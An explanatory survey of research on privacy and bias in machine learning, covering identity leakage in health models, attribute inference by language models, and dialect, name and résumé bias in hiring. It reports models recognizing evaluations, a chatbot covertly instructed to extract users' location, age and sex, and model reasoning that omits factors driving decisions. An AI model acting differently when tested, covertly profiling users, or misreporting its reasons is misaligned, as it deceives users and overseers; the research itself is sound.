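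### Recognizing the patient instead of the illness

Learning to identify people can also make a health model seem more accurate than it is. Phones and watches make it easy to record each participant many times. If researchers divide the recordings at random into training and test data, most people will appear in both. The model can then do well on the test by recognizing people from the training data and predicting the diagnoses they had there, which doesn't work for new patients.

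*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, a 2017 article by Saeb and colleagues, explains this with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the same people appear in training and testing, a model can score 100 percent by memorizing each person's speed. If it is tested on new people, it will probably misclassify the slow healthy person and the fast patient and score about 50 percent. Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used repeated recordings for diagnosis, and 28 of them had split the data by recording rather than by person.

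Malekzadeh and Cavallaro (2018), in *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences*, give scores for both ways of splitting the data. Their network predicted sex from phone recordings, and the problem is the same as for a diagnosis because the right answer is the same for all of a person's recordings. They tested it first on later recordings of the people in the training data, and then on people it had never seen:

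| Collection | Same people | New people | Always answering "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, 24 people | 95.2% | 75.4% | 58.3% |
| MobiAct, 48 people | 93.7% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

On new people from MobiAct, the network was 66 percent accurate, no better than answering "male" every time. On new people from MotionSense, it beat that baseline but did worse than a rule based on height alone, which predicted sex with more than 80 percent accuracy. Much of what looked like recognition of sex was probably recognition of individuals. However, Malekzadeh and Cavallaro also report 92.8 percent accuracy on sex when the network was trained on MobiAct and MotionSense stood in for new users. That result is hard to reconcile with this explanation or with the 66 percent for new people within MobiAct.

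In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how much a model trained to detect an illness relies on recognizing people instead. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants but gave all of one person's recordings the same new label. The new labels were unrelated to disease, so a model could predict them only by recognizing people. When they split the data by recording, any AUC reliably above 0.5 had to come from identity.

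Researchers shuffled the diagnoses attached to voice recordings that 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it had made on their phones. With the shuffled diagnoses, the model's typical AUC was 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses was about the same, so there was no sign that the model had learned anything about the disease. In a second task, where participants tapped on the phone's screen, the real diagnoses gave a clearly higher AUC than most of the shuffled ones, so the model had learned something about Parkinson's as well as about individuals. The effect of identity weakened as the researchers added more people, but it was still present with 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping.

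Some researchers defend splitting data by recording rather than by person. They argue that people with the same illness differ so much that a model trained without a given patient's data may miss a pattern it needs, which makes its score too low. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence of this in their data, but not enough to explain the difference in scores between the two kinds of split. They recommend recruiting more people and always splitting by person.

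*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little) objects that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. The split gives a more realistic score but does not by itself improve the model. A network trained on 22 people can still learn to recognize them instead of the illness, and a test on new people will only reveal the failure. Splitting by recording is reasonable when a product, such as a watch that adjusts to its owner, will be used on the people who supplied its training data.

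### Hiding identity in motion data

Malekzadeh and colleagues tried to remove identity from phone recordings before an application receives them. Their autoencoder runs on the phone and turns a recording X into an altered recording X′. It trains to minimize

β₁ I(U; X′) − β₂ I(T; X′) + β₃ d(X, X′),

where U is the user, T the activity, I the mutual information and d the average squared difference between the recordings. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ set the balance between hiding the user, preserving the activity and changing the data as little as possible. The researchers also had to prevent a trivial solution in which the network always makes Anna's data look like Ben's and Ben's like Anna's. An attacker who noticed the swap could simply reverse it. They therefore penalized the network whenever a classifier was confident about any identity, right or wrong.

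The autoencoder's altered recordings were as useful as the originals for recognizing activities, and a classifier's accuracy at identifying users fell from 96 to 7 percent. But that classifier was trained only on the original recordings. When the researchers instead reduced the recordings from 50 to 5 measurements a second, the classifier trained on original data identified 14 percent of users, while one trained on the reduced data identified more than 60 percent. An attacker who trained on the autoencoder's output might also do much better than 7 percent.

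Malekzadeh and Cavallaro did run this stronger test when they hid sex with a similar method, and a new classifier trained on the altered recordings found almost nothing useful. Hiding sex also made height and weight harder to estimate, because both are related to sex. The benefit does not extend to every attribute, however. *Deep Learning for Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2020) warns that adversarial training protects only the kind of information that engineers choose.

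Low accuracy can also be misleading. *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (2020) reports that its method reduced the accuracy of predicting sex from 95.5 to 21.2 percent. Because there were only two possible answers, an attacker who knew this could reverse every prediction and be right 78.8 percent of the time. Malekzadeh and Cavallaro avoided this problem by training their network to bring the classifier's output close to 0.5, the value at which both answers are rated equally likely.

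People identified through Wi-Fi can't use any of these methods because they don't supply the data. Protection has to come from the routers and devices around them. Todt and colleagues found that sending fewer signal reports barely reduced accuracy, and they note that encrypting the reports would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes altering the reports with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which most earlier countermeasures lack.

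## Personal attributes that language models infer from text

Writing can identify people much as movement does. Language models are trained to predict the next word of a text, and information about the writer improves that prediction. Their training therefore favors learning personal attributes more strongly than the training of the models in earlier sections. A disease detector, for example, encodes race largely because nothing in its training removes the information.

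### Why next-word prediction rewards guessing the writer

Suppose a text has reached the words "a bag of," and the next word is either "crisps" or "chips." Half the writers are British and choose "crisps" 90 percent of the time. The other half are American and choose "chips" just as often. A model that ignores nationality does best by giving each word a probability of 50 percent. The usual training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next, so here it is 1 bit.

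Now suppose the writer has already used the spelling "colour," which makes it 95 percent likely that they are British. The best prediction averages over the groups g that the writer might belong to:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(g | text) · p(next word | text, g).

This gives "crisps" a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the average error falls to 0.58 bits. Training strengthens whatever in the network reduces the error in this way.

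The formula describes a good prediction but doesn't show how a network arrives at it. A direct link from "colour" to "crisps" would improve the prediction just as much, without any stored guess about nationality. But nationality also affects thousands of other words, so a single guess about it could replace many separate links.

Spelling is only one kind of cue. Topic, idiom and local references also help, as in this invented message:

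"Can't do Thursday, I'm marking mocks till six and then it's parents' evening for our lad. Saturday's fine if the Metro's running. I'll bring your grey coat."

Mocks are practice exams that British pupils take before the national ones, so the writer probably teaches at a secondary school in Britain, which is consistent with the spelling "grey". The parents' evening suggests that the writer has a son at school and is therefore between 30 and 55. "Our lad" is a northern English idiom. Many cities have a Metro, but in the north of England the name suggests Newcastle and Sunderland. Teachers' pay scales are public, so the job also indicates a rough income. Nothing in the message reveals the writer's sex, and a model that answered "female" would be guessing from the high proportion of women among British teachers.

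### Asking a model to profile a writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of how well general-purpose language models infer personal attributes from text when asked. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn," a traffic maneuver used there.

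The researchers labeled the profiles by hand, which took about 112 hours, and used those labels as the correct answers. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, while the models were given only the comments. GPT-4's first guess still matched the human label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. The accuracy of its first guess ranged from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex. The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labelers and were 240 times as fast.

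These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm their attributes. The sample also favored revealing text, since the profiles came from forums likely to contain personal details and the researchers counted only labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 can usually work out an attribute when a careful person can, but not that it can work out 85 percent of any given user's attributes.

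Standard anonymization gave limited protection. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to blank out places, names, organizations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the easiest attributes, which writers had often stated outright, but only from 78 to 64 percent on those of medium difficulty, because the tool left slang and context in place.

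A chatbot can also get users to reveal personal attributes in conversation. In 224 simulated conversations, GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot was friendly but had secret instructions to find out where each user lived, their age and their sex, while the users had instructions not to reveal this information. The chatbot's guesses were right 59 percent of the time.

### What the 2026 tests add

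Staab and colleagues judged their Reddit data too sensitive to publish, so many later studies use SynthPAI, a public collection introduced in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). Language models wrote its 7,823 comments while playing 300 invented people. The tests in this section differ in who produced the text and where the labels came from:

| Collection | Who produced the text | Source of the labels |
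|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues' Reddit profiles | Reddit users | The researchers' reading |
| SynthPAI | Language models | Invented profiles |
| PANDORA | Reddit users | Users' own profile tags |
| SPARC | Podcast speakers | Mostly software that analyzed their voices |
| PRISM | Chatbot users | Users' own survey answers |

A model that plays a 45-year-old taxi driver may write what people expect such a driver to write, so another language model may guess the driver's age or job more easily than it would from a real driver's writing. High scores on SynthPAI are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of how well a model can infer the attributes of real people.

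In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) test a system that converts each post into a network of linked facts, such as jobs, places and family roles, and records which post each fact came from. It correctly inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes in SynthPAI, a synthetic dataset. Giving a model all of a person's comments, as Staab and colleagues had done, did slightly better, at 88.7 percent. On the real Reddit histories in PANDORA, where Khan and colleagues tested only age and sex, GraphProfiler scored 84.6 percent and the simpler method 92.1 percent. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

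GraphProfiler's advantage is that it can trace a guess to specific posts. On PANDORA, the posts it cited typically made up only about 3 percent of a person's history. A model given only those posts got 52 percent of the attributes right, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. A person who wants to hide an attribute may therefore need to change only a few posts, although the same information may appear elsewhere.

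Models infer less about a speaker's demographics from transcribed speech. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave models two passages from podcast transcripts and asked whether the speakers were the same person, or shared a sex, age group or accent. They report the equal error rate, measured at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50 percent. The two best models had rates of 25 to 29 percent for recognizing the same speaker in different episodes. They had rates of 38 and 42 percent for sex on one of the two podcast collections, and were close to guessing for age. The age labels, which were assigned by software, may partly explain the poor result for age, since human listeners agreed with them in only 64 percent of the recordings checked.

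Personal attributes are even harder to infer from ordinary chatbot conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a set of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various chatbots. They asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to infer seven attributes from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, sex (59 versus 50 percent) and English proficiency (70 versus 59 percent). On education it scored 33 percent, while always guessing the largest group scored 60 percent.

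This is consistent with the results on Reddit. Staab and colleagues had about 11 comments per person and tested only attributes that a human reader could identify. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested every attribute that participants disclosed, even if the conversation contained no sign of it. How much a model can infer depends at least as much on what a person has written as on the model.

### Attributes nobody asked the model to infer

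In all these tests, someone asked a model to infer the attribute. A chatbot may also encode facts about its user while answering questions about something else.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested whether personal attributes could be predicted from a model's memory. Some recent language models compress much of the text they have processed into a fixed-size block of numbers, which they update with every word. A service can keep this block and reuse it later in the conversation. Fu and colleagues ran the comments of each SynthPAI author through a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and took 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in the block. They trained a probe to predict age from these numbers and tested it on other authors. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Probes also predicted sex,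 relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common category.

The authors were synthetic, so the error could be larger for real people. But the experiment shows that information revealed in a conversation can remain after its text is deleted. In a separate test with invented users, probes could still detect some private facts after 24 further exchanges on other subjects.

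#### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chatbot internally represents its user and whether that representation changes its answers. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model, because they needed access to its internal numbers. They used language models to generate thousands of conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, sex, level of education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes to read these attributes.

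The researchers' most accurate probes, at 94 to 98 percent, read the model's representation after an added unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is." Adding this sentence comes close to asking the model to infer the attribute. A second set of probes read the representation at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and was 91 to 96 percent accurate. This second result is better evidence that the model encodes the attributes unasked.

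The researchers then altered the representation while the model was answering. If x is the representation and v the direction that a probe associates with an attribute, they replaced x with

x + N·v,

where N sets the strength of the change. They did this in ten layers of the network, for 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 compared answers produced with opposite settings, such as "male" and "female," and matched them to the right setting in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Some effects were troubling. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to "low," it stated that there were no direct flights.

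Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it. In a trial with 19 people, the dashboard was right about age, sex and education 78 percent of the time after six turns. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 percent of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The trial gives better evidence that the encoded attributes affect answers than that the dashboard is accurate. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard showed that it had inferred he was a woman.

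Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, questions what the probes' accuracy means. An attribute may be so obvious from a conversation's wording that a simple word-based classifier can predict it, in which case a successful probe shows little about what the chatbot has worked out. Garg proposes comparing a probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input:

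share of the available room = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe's high accuracy can't establish that a chatbot represents its user unless it is compared with a floor computed from the text alone. If the floor is 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.98, a probe that scores 0.92 has covered only a quarter of the range between them. Garg re-examined four well-known claims from probing studies, including the claim that language models represent their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up against such a floor, but the text itself largely explained others.

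The altered answers are stronger evidence because they show that the model can use the attribute as well as encode it. They don't show how much the attribute affects answers in normal conversation, where the signal may be much weaker than the one the researchers added.

When Neplenbroek and colleagues probed two newer models for users' demographics in real conversations, the probes did better than guessing but still poorly. The models' advice also differed little between groups. The researchers recorded the models' actual answers, whereas an earlier study, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), had compared the probabilities that models gave to "yes" and "no" after conversations with different users. For questions about what salary to ask for, statistically significant differences between the groups that differed most averaged $342 a year. Individual conversations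 could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000, and their topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. However, topics vary between groups, so they are partly proxies for demographics.

Other experiments find strong effects when the cues are clear. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic hints. In five models, an internal signal correlated with how much the hints changed the recommendations, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Removing the signal for a hint could suppress the hint's effect, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses what three open models encode about a user into a short list of numbers, from which probes can recover 13 attributes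 with little loss of accuracy. Changing these numbers changes how the models respond.

A model may also encode a cue without using it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes of a small Llama model identified whether the name at the end of a message was male or female with up to 72 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. Wording style associated with men or women was easier for the probes to detect, and it did affect the answers.

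#### Recognizing a test

A model can also infer things about its situation, including whether someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Because the models were asked, the study doesn't show that they make this distinction unprompted or act on it. If they do, safety tests could give a misleading picture of how they behave in use. Developers have since released much stronger models, so as of late 2026 the 0.83 probably understates what the best ones can do.

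### Rewriting text to hide the writer

People are poor judges of what a text reveals about its writer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from SynthPAI, each of which revealed one of eight attributes. On average, participants recognized the revealed attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

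Participants then learned which attribute the text revealed and tried to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28 percent of their attempts prevented a language model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded half the time.

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, because it usually kept the revealing detail. Making the detail more general worked better. One text mentioned an executed monarch and a ghost in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace," which still revealed the city. A participant hid the city by writing "the local ghost story spot" and changing the monarch to an executed man.

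Automated tools can search text for clues to personal attributes. In adversarial rewriting, one language model tries to infer an attribute from the text, and another uses the first model's reasoning to revise the text, over several rounds. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a step that marks the words most likely to reveal the attribute. On SynthPAI, this method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring attributes from 71 to 34 percent, while an earlier version of adversarial rewriting reduced it to 42 percent.

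Rewriting has a cost, because the details that reveal a person are often part of what they want to say. Someone asking for advice about retirement may have to mention their age. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, designed a method, IntentAnony, that first identifies the purpose of a message and then tries to hide only what the purpose does not require. They compared it with other methods on SynthPAI:

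| Method | Attributes still inferred | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 61% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 58% | 0.53 |
| Blanking out names, places and numbers | 50% | 0.81 |
| RUPTA, which balances privacy and usefulness | 47% | 0.85 |
| IntentAnony | 41% | 0.92 |
| Adversarial rewriting | 33% | 0.72 |

The quality score combines readability, preserved meaning, freedom from invented details and overlap with the original wording, so it favors methods that change little. Adversarial rewriting hides the most but departs further from the original than IntentAnony does. Paraphrasing does badly on both measures, which matches what Wang and colleagues found when people tried it.

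The results varied widely between attributes, which the averages do not show. After IntentAnony or adversarial rewriting, a model could infer location at most 14 percent of the time but sex at least 75 percent of the time. Often only a few words reveal a location, and a tool can replace them. The cues to a writer's sex may be spread through the whole text. Also, with only two options, a blind guess is right about half the time.

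Yan and colleagues also searched for a string of words and symbols that, when added to the end of a text, makes the attacker's model refuse to infer anything. Combined with rewriting, this reduced the accuracy of several open models to below 5 percent. But the search needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not provide for their closed models. An attacker who notices the string can also delete it.

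## Language models that judge people by dialect, name and résumé

An inference about a writer matters most when it changes a decision about that person. In a famous early example from hiring, Amazon began building software in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that the software had learned to favor men, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*.

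### Amazon's abandoned tool

Dastin's account relies on anonymous people familiar with the project. They said the team had built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to recognize about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants had, such as programming. They lowered the scores of résumés that contained the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured."

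A résumé-screening model can penalize women without inferring anyone's sex, because it only needs a direct link from a word to a lower score. The report does not show whether Amazon's models had learned anything more general. Amazon edited them to ignore the terms it had found, but other proxies for sex could still have had the same effect.

It is unclear whether the tool harmed anyone. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates," but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin didn't report how much the models lowered women's scores, or whether any woman lost out on a job as a result. The models also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

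### The same message in two dialects

A writer's dialect can affect how a model judges them even if the text never mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. It has its own consistent grammar. For example, the "be" in "they be feelin too real" marks something that happens regularly.

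The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into Standardized American English. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. For an adjective x, the comparison is essentially

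q(x) = average over all pairs of log [ p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standardized American English) ].

A positive q means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The two texts in a pair have the same meaning, so the difference should come from the dialect. People who speak different dialects often write about different things, so the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

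Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the three older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid." Americans surveyed in 1933 and 1951 also put these among their top five for African Americans. But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant."

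Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English less with jobs overall, and least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they associated most with these speakers included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used the standard dialect. In hypothetical cases where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 percent of African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of standard dialect speakers.

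The only evidence in these trials was a text by the defendant, so the figures show that dialect can change a verdict but not how much it would matter in a real case. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against unusual English could not adequately explain the results.

### Why training against open racism missed it

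Developers remove some openly racist text from the training data. Many then train the model further on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions about African Americans, but did not change significantly for dialect (−1.15 to −1.03).

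The researchers' explanation is that people recognize open racism and train models to avoid it, while the usual feedback data contains no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is also evidence against the idea that the prejudice comes from difficulty processing the dialect.

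Feedback training can also work against the dialect. It often uses a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models frequently gave texts in African American English lower scores than equivalent texts in standard English. The models were also about 4 percent less accurate, on average, at predicting human preferences for those in African American English.

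Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose that a model's safeguards work only if it detects that a question concerns race. They compared versions of Llama 3 with and without training for safety and helpfulness. This training reduced the model's open agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative words from 50 to 8 percent. But when the researchers asked the model to pair words, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative ones rose from 64 to 91 percent, where 50 percent would show no preference. Internally, the trained model represented "black" mainly as a color. When the researchers inserted a representation of race into a smaller trained model, that model's share fell from 97 to 71 percent.

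This result is hard to interpret because a model that reads "black" as a color may be reproducing color symbolism rather than judging people. Sun and colleagues also did not test dialect. Still, if a model can react to a dialect without activating the safeguards that an open mention of race would, their proposal would explain why dialect prejudice survives.

### Dialect in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3.1 model to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on positive traits, but most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52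 percent larger. This matters for hiring because employers often rank candidates against one another. Training the Llama model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) added two Nigerian varieties of English and asked ten models about tenants, neighbors and roommates. The models associated negative adjectives more with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with the standard American versions. The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue." For Pidgin, the models also raised the probability of opposites such as "loud" and "quiet," so part of the effect may be a general disturbance from unfamiliar text. Such a disturbance doesn't easily explain why "foreign"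 had the largest increase among the negative adjectives for a neighbor, at 135 percent.

Nigerian Standard English attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English in all three settings. Abdullah and Orji conclude that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' identity. But a language model produced the Nigerian versions, and they may simply have been more polished than the American tweets.

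*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It compares the effects of dialect and names. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of "yes" answers compared with the same text in standard English or with a White name.

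| Cue in the text | "Hireable" | "Self-disciplined" |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | −30.5 | −14.8 |
| Black name | +3.1 | −6.0 |
| Arab name | +7.6 | −2.6 |
| Asian name | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| Hispanic name | −0.1 | −2.8 |

All 19 models rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, yet all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that this is because an auditor can easily notice a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily," but is less likely to check dialect. Developers may therefore have overcorrected the visible problem while leaving other stereotypes in place. The lower ratings for self-discipline fit this explanation, but the study could not examine how the developers trained their models.

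The dialect figures may also overstate the effect of dialect when a model sees one applicant at a time. Törnberg gave the models texts in batches of ten that mixed both dialects, which may have amplified the effect as Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons did. The names, selected by an automated method, are also flawed, since the list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is Indian.

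### Hiring tests with realistic details

Earlier studies had found that language models treated otherwise identical résumés almost equally when the prompt told them not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every test included one of four instructions against bias.

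The gaps in interview rates were at most about 2 percentage points with a simple prompt. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. Adding Meta's details raised the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

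Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's description contained phrases about diversity that might have encouraged this, but removing them made little difference.

In another test, the researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. The models favored candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Anonymizing a résumé may therefore not prevent a model from responding to race.

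Karvonen and Marks also edited the representations of four open models. Using a separate set of artificial texts, they took the average difference between a model's representations of Black and White people as a direction associated with race, and found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its representation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. (The next section explains the mathematics of such methods.) The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest losses in the two Gemma 3 models.

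### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Employers may not be able to catch this kind of bias by reading a model's explanation. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three models in conditions where race or sex had affected interview rates, and found no mention of either. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or sex.

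Researchers can check for such influences only if they think to test them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model looks at a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
2. It rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
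4. The researchers count the decisions that flip in each direction. If the factor has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.
5. They report a hidden influence if the counts differ by more than chance and the model cites the factor in at most 30 percent of the flipped cases.

Researchers tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. The hidden effects were typically 3 to 5 percentage points. Every effect of sex favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minority groups. They also found effects from factors that earlier studies had not tested. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement.

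In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its written reasoning described the same level of debt as too high in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. The model generates this reasoning as output too, and it doesn't have to describe what produced the decision, so the omissions don't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

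Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. The method drops factors that a model mentions often, sometimes even if the model calls them irrelevant, so Grok's shorter list of hidden influences is not good evidence that race affects it less.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain factors, and the method found 85 percent of these planted biases. It can miss any factor that the first language model doesn't suggest. Rewriting an application may also change more than intended, although an automatic check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors for this reason.

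### Why results differ

Other hiring studies find gaps in the opposite direction or no gap. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), models read job advertisements and chose between an equally qualified man and woman. The most balanced model chose the woman 41 percent of the time. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one study in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women, and another in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

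The form of the question may explain some of this. A model choosing between two equally qualified people has little except their sex to go on and may follow stereotypes about the job, whereas a model scoring a full résumé has other information to use. The wording of the advertisement matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favor non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led them to penalize those candidates. The size of these effects varied between models, so a result for one model and one advertisement is weak evidence about others.

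Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that whether applicants were rated or ranked had about as large an effect as their names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) adds that models tend to favor an answer because of its position in a list. If a test always puts the White candidate first, this tendency can look like racial bias.

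Results from one country may not apply in another. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a study that changed the sex, caste and region suggested by names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Another Indian study, on selection by occupation, found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

A finding of "no significant effect" may also mean only that the test was too small to detect a real gap. Suppose that changing the name flips 10 percent of decisions, 6.5 percent one way and 3.5 percent the other, for a gap of 3 points. In a test of 200 résumés, the flips would split 13 to 7, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. With 2,000 résumés, the split would be 130 to 70, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than one time in 10,000.

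### Changing the cue or the representation

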